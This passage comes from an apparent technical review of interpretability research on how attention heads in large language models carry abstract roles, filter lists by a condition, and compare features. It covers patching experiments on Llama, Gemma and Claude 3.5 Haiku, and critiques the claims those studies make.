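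The researchers also located the heads that matter for the task by patching them one at a time. The heads that respond to the examples are mostly in layers 17 to 40. Before about layer 38, they attend to the descriptions, arrows and words in the examples. After about layer 40, the important heads attend mainly to the new description and the final arrow. Xu and colleagues believe that the heads in layers 17 to 40 build the subspace, because they write more strongly in its directions than other heads. The evidence for this link is correlational, although the patching shows that the heads affect the answer.

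Attention in this model shifts from the examples to the question in deeper layers. The researchers found a similar division in other models, though smaller models relied less clearly on the subspace.

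## Heads that track abstract roles in rule-learning tasks

When a model infers that a task is to give opposites, it can use what it has learned about words like "hot" and "cold". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where this knowledge doesn't help. Each prompt gives two examples of a pattern made of random tokens, then an unfinished one. For instance, the first line is "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the second is "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", and the third stops after "ks ^ ixe ^".

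The pattern here is A-B-A, so the next token should be "ks". In other prompts the pattern is A-B-B, and the last item repeats the second. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, gave the right token 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, mark the last item of each complete example with its role, A or B.
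2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in intermediate layers, use those marks to predict the role of the missing item.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, fetch the token that fills this role in the unfinished example.

If this is right, the model goes from tokens to roles and then back to tokens, so abstraction doesn't simply grow with depth. GPT-2 small similarly ends its name task by copying a name.

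### Separating roles from tokens

A head that carries the role A and a head that carries the token "ks" could both help the model answer "ks". To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one (without the separators):

| Rule | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-B-A | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| A-B-B | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

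Every example ends with the same token in both prompts, but that token repeats the first item in one prompt and the second item in the other. The researchers ran the A-B-A prompt and patched in a head's output from the A-B-B prompt. If the output carries a role, the patch should make the model more likely to repeat "ixe", the second item of "ks ixe". Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, a head whose output carried only the right answer couldn't have this effect. They also patched in the opposite direction and averaged the results.

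For each head, they calculated

$$s = \big[z^*(\text{ixe}) - z^*(\text{ks})\big] - \big[z(\text{ixe}) - z(\text{ks})\big]$$

where $z$ is the score the model gives a token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $z^*$ is the same score after the patch. If "ks" leads "ixe" by 4 before the patch and by 3 after it, $s$ is 1. A positive score therefore means that the preference shifted, even if the answer stayed the same.

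The researchers found the symbol abstraction heads by patching at the last item of each complete example, and the symbolic induction heads by patching at the final "^". To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and replaced only the tokens of the unfinished example, so that the right answer changed from "ks" to "ixe".

| Heads | Layers | Attend from → to (A-B-A prompt) | What they seem to move |
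| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol abstraction | Early | second "iac" → first "iac" | The role of this item |
| Symbolic induction | Intermediate | final "^" → last item of each complete example | The role of the missing item |
| Retrieval | Late | final "^" → "ks" | The token "ks" |

On an attention map, the first two kinds would be easy to mistake for simpler heads. Symbol abstraction heads connect two copies of a token, as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small do. An ordinary induction head at the final "^" would also attend to the last items of the examples, because each follows an earlier "^", but it would attend to the middle items for the same reason. Across all heads in the model, however, the symbolic induction score was almost unrelated to prefix matching, the usual test for induction heads (a correlation of 0.11). It was closely related to the function vector score (0.86), so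 Yang and colleagues consider symbolic induction heads and function vector heads to be essentially the same.

Removing heads of any of the three kinds, starting with the highest-scoring, quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. This is strong evidence that the model needs all three kinds for this task. The researchers didn't report what else the model could no longer do, so some of these heads may be important for many tasks.

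### What the heads compare and what they write

Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' internal vectors across prompts in which the same token had different roles. The vectors should be similar whenever the role is the same if they represent roles, or whenever the token is the same if they represent tokens. The table gives the correlation of the measured similarities with each prediction, roles first and tokens second.

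| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | tested separately | tested separately | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The retrieval heads fit the proposal well, since their queries represent a role and their outputs represent a token. The symbol abstraction heads fit it less well. Under the proposal, they should find the matching token by comparing tokens, but their keys resemble roles more than tokens.

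The researchers used longer patterns, such as A-A-B-A and A-B-C-B, to separate two explanations of how symbolic induction heads choose where to attend. If the heads performed induction on roles, they would look for the role that came just before. Their queries and keys matched this prediction only weakly (0.33 and 0.29). They better matched the prediction that the heads look for the same position in an earlier example (0.63 and 0.73). The heads therefore seem to find their source mostly by its position in the example and then copy the role there. This is simpler than continuing a sequence of roles, which is what their name suggests they do.

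### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching tests on 12 more models, this time with ten examples per prompt. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, solved the task almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for A-B-A and none for A-B-B, but they had heads that passed the tests for the other two stages. Finding heads that pass the later tests is therefore not enough to show that a model has the whole three-stage process.

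Llama 3.1 70B also had the three stages in two harder tasks. In one, the model had to change a string of letters, for example by replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet ("i j k" to "i j l"). Fetching a token is not enough for this task. The feed-forward networks that mattered came mostly after the retrieval heads, so the model probably fetches the old letter first and then changes it. In the other task, the model had to give a synonym or an antonym, depending on the examples.

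The stages came in the same order across tasks, but different heads often carried them out. Heads with high symbolic induction scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). The correlation between scores for A-B-A and A-B-B was 0.54. Retrieval scores on the synonym and antonym task were almost unrelated to those on the other two tasks.

### Training models that develop these heads

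Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained very small transformers on eight-digit patterns. Each prompt filled one pattern, such as A-A-B-B-C-C-A-C, with four different sets of digits. The test used patterns absent from training. Four of five two-layer models predicted the last digit with at least 96% accuracy, while one-layer models failed.

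In the successful models, one head attended from most digits to the digit in an earlier example that came next in the pattern. Al-Saeedi and Härmä call it an abstraction head, though it is more like the symbolic induction heads of Yang and colleagues. Every example had the same length, so the head could do this by attending a fixed distance back, without representing roles.

A more thorough study is *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by Li and Webb (2026). Webb also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Li and Webb trained models the size of GPT-2 small on prompts with a complete A-B-A or A-B-B example and an unfinished one. Patching pointed to three candidate symbol abstraction heads, all in the first layer. These heads attend from the third token to its earlier copy, and their outputs are similar for prompts with the same rule even when the tokens differ.

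It is easy to see how a first-layer head could do this. In these models, the hidden state entering the first layer is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, $x_j = t_j + p_j$. Suppose a head's QK circuit compares only the token parts, and its OV circuit reads only the position part. At the third token, its output would then be roughly

$$W_O W_V\, p_1 \ \text{ for A-B-A} \qquad\qquad W_O W_V\, p_2 \ \text{ for A-B-B}$$

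whatever the tokens are. Li and Webb didn't test whether their heads work exactly like this, but it shows that an output can be independent of the tokens without much processing. Depth is clearly not required.

The study found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads in this model. Instead, the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed gradually. In layers 0 to 4, a probe trained on one rule could identify which of the last two tokens had role A under the other rule. From layer 7 onwards, the probe identified the right answer. So this model also goes from representing roles to representing tokens, but by a different mechanism.

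To find out which training conditions matter, Li and Webb averaged the hidden states at the third token over many prompts for each rule, which gave a vector $\hat{e}_A$ for A-B-A and a vector $\hat{e}_B$ for A-B-B. They then swapped one for the other in every layer $\ell$ of a new A-B-A prompt:

$$x^{(\ell)} \leftarrow x^{(\ell)} - \hat{e}^{(\ell)}_A + \hat{e}^{(\ell)}_B$$

The flip rate is how often the model then gives the answer the other rule requires. It was measured when each model first reached 95% accuracy.

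| What varied in training | Less varied data | More varied data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of different prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens that only ever had one role | near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

The first row is the least informative, because models trained on few prompts didn't learn the task well enough to solve new ones. In the other rows the models solved new prompts, so a low flip rate there suggests they used another method. With enough extra training, even models that saw only 50 different tokens developed a high flip rate. A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy levelled off, possibly because it was too small to learn the other method.

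A network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture for symbolic mechanisms. The result could also mean that the flip rate is not a very demanding test. Any network that stores the rule as a fixed direction, independent of the tokens, could pass it, even without anything like symbol abstraction heads.

### Heads sensitive to structure and heads sensitive to content

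Random tokens make abstraction easier because they have little meaning that could interfere with a rule. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared language models with people on everyday situations. In one scenario, something is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. 79% of people correctly said that the thing would get colder when it was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

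For each problem, Studdiford and Lupyan made two kinds of altered prompt. Changing "The painting is North of Ali" to "The painting is South of Ali" alters the relation, which should affect the answer. Changing "painting" to "mountain" alters only the content, which shouldn't affect the answer. They patched each head's activations from the altered prompts into the original and measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed. A head is abstraction-sensitive if patching from the first kind of prompt has a large effect, and content-sensitive if patching from the second kind does.

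In Gemma 4 12B, the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers. Studdiford and Lupyan consider this consistent with earlier work that places abstract operations in later layers. The result seems to conflict with the early symbol abstraction heads in Llama, but the two studies define abstraction very differently. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, a head that only carries the word "North" would count as abstraction-sensitive, because the altered prompt has a different word. Yang and colleagues kept the token the same and changed only its role.

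The researchers then removed the top heads of each kind by setting their outputs to zero:

| Heads removed | Match with human accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content-sensitive | Fell quickly, and by more than with random heads | Fell more than with random heads |
| Abstraction-sensitive | Fell less than with random heads | Fell less than with content-sensitive heads |

The results for human accuracy also held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people in these tasks because both match patterns, although they accept that the models represent abstract structure too. The evidence that content-sensitive heads matter is good, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Studdiford and Lupyan did not match the random heads by layer, and removing early heads may do more damage because every later layer depends on them. Gemma 4 12B was right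 only 61% of the time with two options, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### Whether "symbolic" is the right word

Yang and colleagues call a mechanism symbolic if it represents a variable the same way whatever the variable's value, and if the variable points to a value stored elsewhere. The retrieval heads are good evidence for the second condition, because they use a role to find a token at another position.

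The best evidence for the first property is a probe that identified the rule with 98.6% accuracy from the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads, and with 98.1% accuracy from those of the symbolic induction heads. The test prompts used none of the tokens from the probe's training, so at least part of each output is independent of the tokens. But the outputs also contain some information about token identity. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues said that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three stages, and that this might explain why content affects reasoning in language models.

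A more basic problem is that A-B-A and A-B-B are too simple to show what the role is. The third item has role A exactly when the rule is A-B-A, which is also exactly when it matches the first item. A head that encoded only "same as the first item" would therefore pass both the patching test and the probe. That encoding is abstract, since it applies to any token, but it is not necessarily a variable in the sense used in algebra or programming. The synonym and antonym task avoids this problem because it has no repeated items. However, the model used different heads for the two relations in that task, and one would expect a general system for handling symbols to use the same ones.

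The roles may still depend on a prompt's format even if they don't depend on its tokens. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out, because they presented each of their tasks in a single format. The function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues studied depended heavily on format, and in Llama 3.1 70B the symbolic induction heads are largely the same as the function vector heads.

These heads are best described as carrying role information that transfers to new tokens. "Symbolic" is reasonable shorthand, but supporting the stronger claim that reasoning in language models depends on symbol processing would require tests that vary role, position and format independently.

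## Heads that search a list for items meeting a condition

Some heads select words that meet a condition, unlike the retrieval heads in Yang and colleagues' tasks, which select a token by its role in a pattern. Suppose a prompt lists "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife", asks which of them is a fruit, and ends with "Answer:". In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads in Llama 3.3 70B that attend from the final colon to the fruit, "Peach". If the question asks for a vehicle instead, the same heads attend to "Truck".

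They call these filter heads, after the filter function in programming. That function takes a collection $C$ and a condition $\psi$, and returns the items that satisfy the condition:

$$\text{filter}(C, \psi) = \{\, c \in C : \psi(c) \text{ is true} \,\}$$

When a question asks for a fruit, a filter head can attend from a colon to "Peach" in the list. The two tokens are unrelated in grammar and meaning, but by this layer the hidden state at the colon contains the condition from the question. The head's query encodes this condition, and its keys encode properties that earlier layers have added to the items, such as being a fruit. Later layers then turn the selected item into the kind of answer the question requires, such as a word or the letter of an option.

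### Moving a condition to another prompt

To test whether the query contains the condition, Sen Sharma and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different lists and different questions:

1. They ran a source prompt, which asks for the fruit in one list, and saved a head's query at the final token.
2. They ran a destination prompt, which asks for the vehicle in another list that also contains a fruit.
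3. They ran the destination prompt again, with the saved query in place of the head's own.

Head 19 in layer 35 attended to the vehicle in the second run and to the fruit in the third, although the destination prompt contains no request for a fruit.

Replacing one head's query often didn't change the model's answer, because other heads still had the original condition. Head 35.19 raised the fruit's score before softmax by 3.55 on average, and the next best head raised it by 1.35. The researchers therefore looked for a set of heads that works together. They gave every head $h$ a switch $m_h$ between its own query and the source query, and trained the switches to favour the target item, here the fruit:

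$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{dest}} \qquad\qquad L = -z_{\text{target}} + \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{target}} z_c + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

Here $z_c$ is the model's score for item $c$ in the destination list $C$. The last term penalises every head in the set, much like the penalty Voita and colleagues used for pruning.

Training selected 79 of the model's 5,120 heads. The heads with the largest individual effects are in layers 28 to 50 of 80, which include the layers where Xu and colleagues saw a conceptual subspace emerge in Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the 79 had slightly negative effects when patched alone, so being selected doesn't show that a head can filter a list by itself.

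The researchers also chose 79 heads by how much more each head attended to the right item than to any wrong one. Patching this set changed the model's answer less often. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* reports a similar problem in newer models, on questions that require matching meaning instead of wording. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by their contribution to the output reduced the score from 0.401 to zero. The best attention-based method of choosing heads reduced it only to 0.292. A head's attention to the right item is therefore only a rough guide to how much the head affects the answer.

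### Where the transfer works

Sen Sharma and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the model ranked the item that meets the source condition above every other item in the destination list. They used only prompts the model had answered correctly, and located the heads with questions about types of object. The table gives the success rates for that condition and four others.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
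| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of object | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The result for professions is good evidence that the heads are not specific to fruit and vehicles. The weaker results for landmarks and nationalities may be partly due to the keys. Llama processes "Jet Li" before the question, when nothing in the prompt has yet made his nationality relevant. Adding a line before the list that told the model to recall each person's nationality raised the success rate from 50.4% to 62.5%, and a similar line for landmarks raised it from 57.6% to 67.0%.

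The transfer almost always failed for rhymes. In other examples, the heads also failed to attend to the right items when the question was about the number of letters or alphabetical order. The model presumably uses other heads to compare spelling or sound.

Longer lists made little difference: success remained near 80% in Llama with seven wrong items in the list. Language and layout also mattered little. Gemma's success rates stayed between 76.0% and 85.2% when the researchers moved queries between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai in every combination. Rates were about 80% to 83% when they moved queries between single-line and bulleted lists. Filter heads in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B did about as well on objects (82.6% and 85.6%) but generalised less well to other tasks.

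The researchers obtained these rates by averaging each source query over several versions of the prompt, with the right answer in a different place each time. Without averaging, success rates were 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and the model sometimes chose the item in the same place as the source answer. The query therefore carries some information about position as well as the condition.

### Which tasks depend on the heads

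Sen Sharma and colleagues located a set of heads for each of six tasks. They disabled each set by letting the final token attend only to the start marker in those heads. This nearly switches a head off, because the start marker is usually an attention sink that contributes little. The table gives Llama's accuracy on prompts it had answered correctly before the heads were disabled.

| Task | Heads disabled | Filter heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
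| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter (multiple choice) | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The first four tasks clearly depend on these heads. The last two mostly don't, even though they also require checking items against a condition, so Llama must have another way to do this.

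Transfers between tasks fit this division. Heads located with one of the first four tasks mostly worked on the other three, with success rates of at least 70%, but they failed on counting. Saved queries transferred less well than the choice of heads. Queries from the tasks about first and last items transferred poorly to other tasks, possibly because they mix the condition with the instruction to take the first or last match.

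Filter heads also differ from the other kinds of head found in the middle layers. Of the 79 filter heads for the first task, only 7 are among the top 79 function vector heads, and only one is among the top 79 concept heads. Disabling the function vector heads left accuracy at 88.3%, and disabling the concept heads left it at 98.2%. In the query transfer test, function vector heads succeeded 0.2% of the time and concept heads 8.0%. That comparison is less fair, because Sen Sharma and colleagues had selected the filter heads for their queries, while researchers had identified the other two kinds by their outputs.

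### Whether the query holds a condition

The transfer still succeeded in 410 of 512 cases (80%) when the researchers took queries from source prompts whose lists contained no right answer. They ran this test to rule out a simpler explanation, that the source query contains the source answer. If that answer was "Cherry", the most similar item in the new list might be "Peach" because both are fruits.

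To test the keys, researchers inserted the source query and also swapped the keys of two items in the destination list. If the source query is for a fruit, and "Peach" has swapped keys with "Knife", the heads should attend to "Knife". The model ranked the item with the fruit's key first in 78.3% of cases, so the keys carry the properties that the query is compared with.

These tests still leave open how abstract the condition is. A query that contained only the meaning of the word "fruit" would match "Peach" by similarity and pass both of them. The head would then link two related words after all, with the colon standing in for "fruit". The researchers also added the query for fruit to the query for vehicles, and the model chose the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65.2% of cases. But the algebra of attention predicts this for any two queries that work by similarity:

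$$(q_{\text{fruit}} + q_{\text{vehicle}})^\top k = q_{\text{fruit}}^\top k + q_{\text{vehicle}}^\top k$$

An item that matches either query gets a high total, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the word "or".

Questions that no single category answers give better evidence that the heads check a condition. The same 79 heads also attend to the right items when a question negates a condition or asks for the odd one out. When a passage about the astronomer Carl Sagan is followed by a question about which information is false, they attend to the end of a sentence that falsely says he won a Pulitzer Prize for *The God Delusion*. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that the model has to read a whole statement before judging whether it is true, which would explain why the heads attend to the last token. However, these are individual examples of attention patterns, without the patching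 tests that support the results for categories.

### Marking items as the model reads them

All these results come from prompts with the question after the list. When the question came first in both prompts, the transfer almost always failed, although Llama answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in either order. In Gemma, the transfer succeeded 82.4% of the time when the question came last in both prompts and 5.5% when it came first in both. When the two prompts had different orders, the success rate was 19.0% or 41.2%, depending on which prompt supplied the query.

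This is probably because Llama and Gemma process text from left to right. If the list comes first, the hidden state at "Peach" can't depend on the question that follows, so the comparison has to happen later. If the question comes first, the model can check "Peach" against the condition immediately and store the result in the hidden state there. At the end of the prompt, it then only has to find the item marked as a match. Programmers call the first strategy lazy evaluation and the second eager evaluation.

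Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for such a mark by replacing the hidden states at each item, in every layer, with those for the same word in a neutral text without a question. Llama's accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last, so the replacement itself does little damage. Since 46.1% is still well above guessing for a list of five items, the model probably has another way to find some answers.

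They also moved the mark to a different item. In an example from the conference slides by Sen Sharma and colleagues, the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife" comes after the question. The researchers took the hidden states at "Monkey" from a prompt that asks for an animal. For every other item, they took the hidden states from a prompt with a condition that the item doesn't meet, such as furniture for "Watch", so only "Monkey" should carry a mark.

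At the same time, they patched the final two tokens in one layer at a time, using a prompt with a different question. One question asks for the fruit and the other for the vehicle, so "Monkey" answers neither. Yet when they patched an early layer at the final tokens, the model consistently chose the marked item. When they patched a late layer, the patch carried over the other prompt's answer. When the question came after the list, moving the mark had almost no effect.

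This is strong evidence that the model evaluates items early when it can. However, the researchers moved whole hidden states, so they didn't isolate the mark or show that it is a single feature. Putting the question first also doesn't completely switch off the other strategy. In that order, patching the final tokens in the middle layers still made the item that meets the source condition more likely, though not enough for the model to choose it.

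### One attention weight with two explanations

A toy example shows why an attention map can't distinguish the two strategies. Suppose each key has three numbers, which represent whether the item is a fruit, is a vehicle and carries a mark. If the question is which item is a fruit, every item except "Peach" scores zero.

| | Comparison at the end | Mark written earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query at the colon | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
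| Key at "Peach" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Key at "Truck" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Weight on "Peach" | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Weight on "Peach" with the query from a vehicle prompt | 0.04 | 0.83 |

In both columns, "Peach" scores 3 and gets a weight of 0.83 among the five items. In the first column, the head finds the fruit by comparing the items with the condition. In the second, an earlier part of the model has already made the comparison and marked "Peach", and the head would attend to it in the same way if the mark meant something else. Only the last row, which uses a query from a vehicle prompt, distinguishes the two cases. If the comparison happens at the end, that query is (0, 3, 0), which moves the attention to "Truck". If the head relies on marks, the query is (0, 0, 3) whatever the question was, so the attention stays on "Peach".

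The order of the prompt can help a reader interpret the map. If the question comes after the list, the line to "Peach" can't depend on a mark that records the answer to that question. If the question comes first, the line could reflect a mark, a comparison or both.

A list of the heads involved may not show which strategy a model is using. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* compared placing the question before and after the options in three Llama 3 models, each on one kind of multiple-choice question. Nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the right answer in both orders. The paper concludes that a "correct answer" feature stored at each option can't be the main mechanism, because such a feature is impossible when the question comes last. But it acknowledges that the same heads could use such a feature when one is available. It also measured only direct contributions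 to the output, which excludes heads that act through later layers. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Sen Sharma and colleagues, who changed the information at the items and found that the order did matter.

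## Explaining attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku by the features that match

The filter-head experiments show that a query can contain a condition, but they need a second prompt to supply that query. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs only one prompt. This method, QK attribution, splits the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work.

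*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) had already studied this model with attribution graphs, which show how features in earlier layers contribute to later features and to the answer. The method treated attention weights as fixed, so a graph can show which position supplied the answer, but not why any head attended there. For example, the graph for the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" has an edge from the "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the answer "Sally".

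### Writing a score as pairs of features

The method uses sparse autoencoders to write the hidden states at both positions as sums of features. Let $a_m$ be the strength of feature $m$ at destination $i$, $b_n$ the strength of feature $n$ at source $j$, and $u_m$ and $u_n$ their directions. The score then becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n\; u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

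The bias terms come from a constant that the autoencoder adds to every hidden state, and the error terms come from whatever it fails to reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues rank all the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The rows are two features at the second "Mary", and the columns are two features at "Sue". Each cell is the product of the two features' strengths and the value that the head's matrices give the pair.

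| Feature at the second "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" (strength 2) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" (strength 2) | 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 3) | 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 | 3 × 1 × 0.50 = 1.5 |

The four cells add up to a score of 5.0. The largest contribution comes from matching a token, as in an ordinary induction head, and the next largest from matching a role. If the text named another aunt, whose name didn't follow "Mary", that name would score 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. Since $e^{5.0-1.7} \approx 27$, "Sue" would get about 27 times as much attention as the other name.

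A large score matters only if the head also moves something useful. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head $h$ contributes to an edge between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, which they call the head's loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = A^h\, a_s\, a_t\; u_t^\top\, W_O^h W_V^h\, u_s$$

Here $A^h$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's position. They restricted this to adjacent layers because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. In each case study, they used the loadings to find the heads responsible for an edge, then used QK attribution to examine why those heads attended where they did.

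### Names of aunts and uncles

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads moves "Sally" from its first occurrence to the second "Aunt". Their scores combine a tendency to attend to names in general with a tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles.

To test the second tendency, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only inside the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, so the information that the heads copy stayed the same. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so the intervention removed the link to this text without removing the model's general information about aunts.

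They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, so no single head is responsible for the copying, even in such a short prompt. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

The induction circuit also needs an earlier head to record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small finds the previous token by position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that copy "Aunt" to "Sally" get most of their score from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding a name" features at "Aunt", and these title features are also active on words like "Mr.". This match fits the word-linking account well. But Kamath and colleagues did not analyse how much position contributes,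 and the model would need position if a text contained several titles and names.

"Name of an aunt or uncle" is a broader property than "previous token was 'Aunt'", since it would also cover the name in "Uncle Bob". It is unclear how much the property depends on meaning rather than on the preceding word. One test would be a text that identifies Sally as someone's aunt without ever calling her "Aunt Sally", but Kamath and colleagues don't report such a test.

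The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt is clearer evidence that heads match on more than one property. "Mary" features in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. In the invented table, if there were only one combined match, the product of the two diagonal cells would equal the product of the other two. The products are 4.5 and 0.06, so the table needs at least two separate matches. Kamath and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the real scores. They also found other contributions, including that these heads generally tend to attend to names, and they call the two-part description a dramatic oversimplification.

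### Opposites

Another prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (big). The attribution graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and a few heads carry them. "Opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key contribute to these heads' attention scores.

When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore attend to "petit" partly because of its grammatical category (adjective) and partly because the prompt asks for an opposite.

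*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined a similar prompt, about the opposite of "large", in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse. Five pairs of queries and keys in late layers carried 80% of the total attribution from the features for "large" to the answer "small". These results agree only partly with those from Claude, although the paper describes them as in agreement. The model's "opposite" features influenced the keys, while the queries depended mainly on features related to brackets at the last token.

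### Correct answers

Given the question "In what year did World War II end?" and the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". An edge from the option label "B" to the answer "B" doesn't explain how the model chose among the three labels.

QK attribution pointed to "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. Part of the heads' score came from the query-side bias, which doesn't depend on the text at the destination. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Neither tendency requires a link in grammar or meaning between the final bracket and "1945".

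Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" features in the keys at option B, in some cases also adding them at option A or C. They report that the model's answer changed with the strength of these features, and that the experiments validate the mechanism. Each change covered the tokens from the content of one answer up to the content of the next, so the experiments don't show which of those tokens the heads rely on.

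The origin of the "correct answer" features is less certain. They seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War II" in the question. Error terms hide the information that came from other positions, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace the judgement further.

In this prompt, the question comes before the options, so the model can mark each option while reading it. Llama seems to do the same with list items when the question comes first.

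### Agreement and conflict

The most unusual heads appeared in a yes-or-no task. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

Instead, a feature for plausible properties was active in the yellow prompt and a feature for conflicting statements was active in the red one. Both received strong inputs from much the same kinds of feature at "banana", but through different heads. Kamath and colleagues call one set concordance heads, which attend when two things agree, and the other discordance heads, which attend when they conflict. The table shows how each match affects the score from the colour to "banana".

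| Heads | "Yellow" and "banana" | "Red" and "banana" | What attending contributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concordance | Raises the score | Lowers the score | "Plausible property" |
| Discordance | Lowers the score | Raises the score | "Conflicting statement" |

Most heads use attention to select a source token, and their output depends on what they copy from it. Here the source is "banana" in both prompts, and its hidden state can't depend on a colour that comes later in the text, so the attention weight carries the result of the comparison. A concordance head adds a vector that favours "Yes" when it attends strongly to "banana", and adds little when it doesn't attend to it.

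An attention map could show one head connecting "yellow" to "banana" and another connecting "red" to "banana". Both would look like a link between a colour and a noun, although the heads push the model towards opposite answers.

To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt, strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. Moderate changes were enough to reduce attention from the colour to "banana" in the concordance heads, increase it in the discordance heads, and change the answer from "Yes" to "No". This test is much more specific than removing whole heads, because it changes only the part of the query that the heads supposedly compare.

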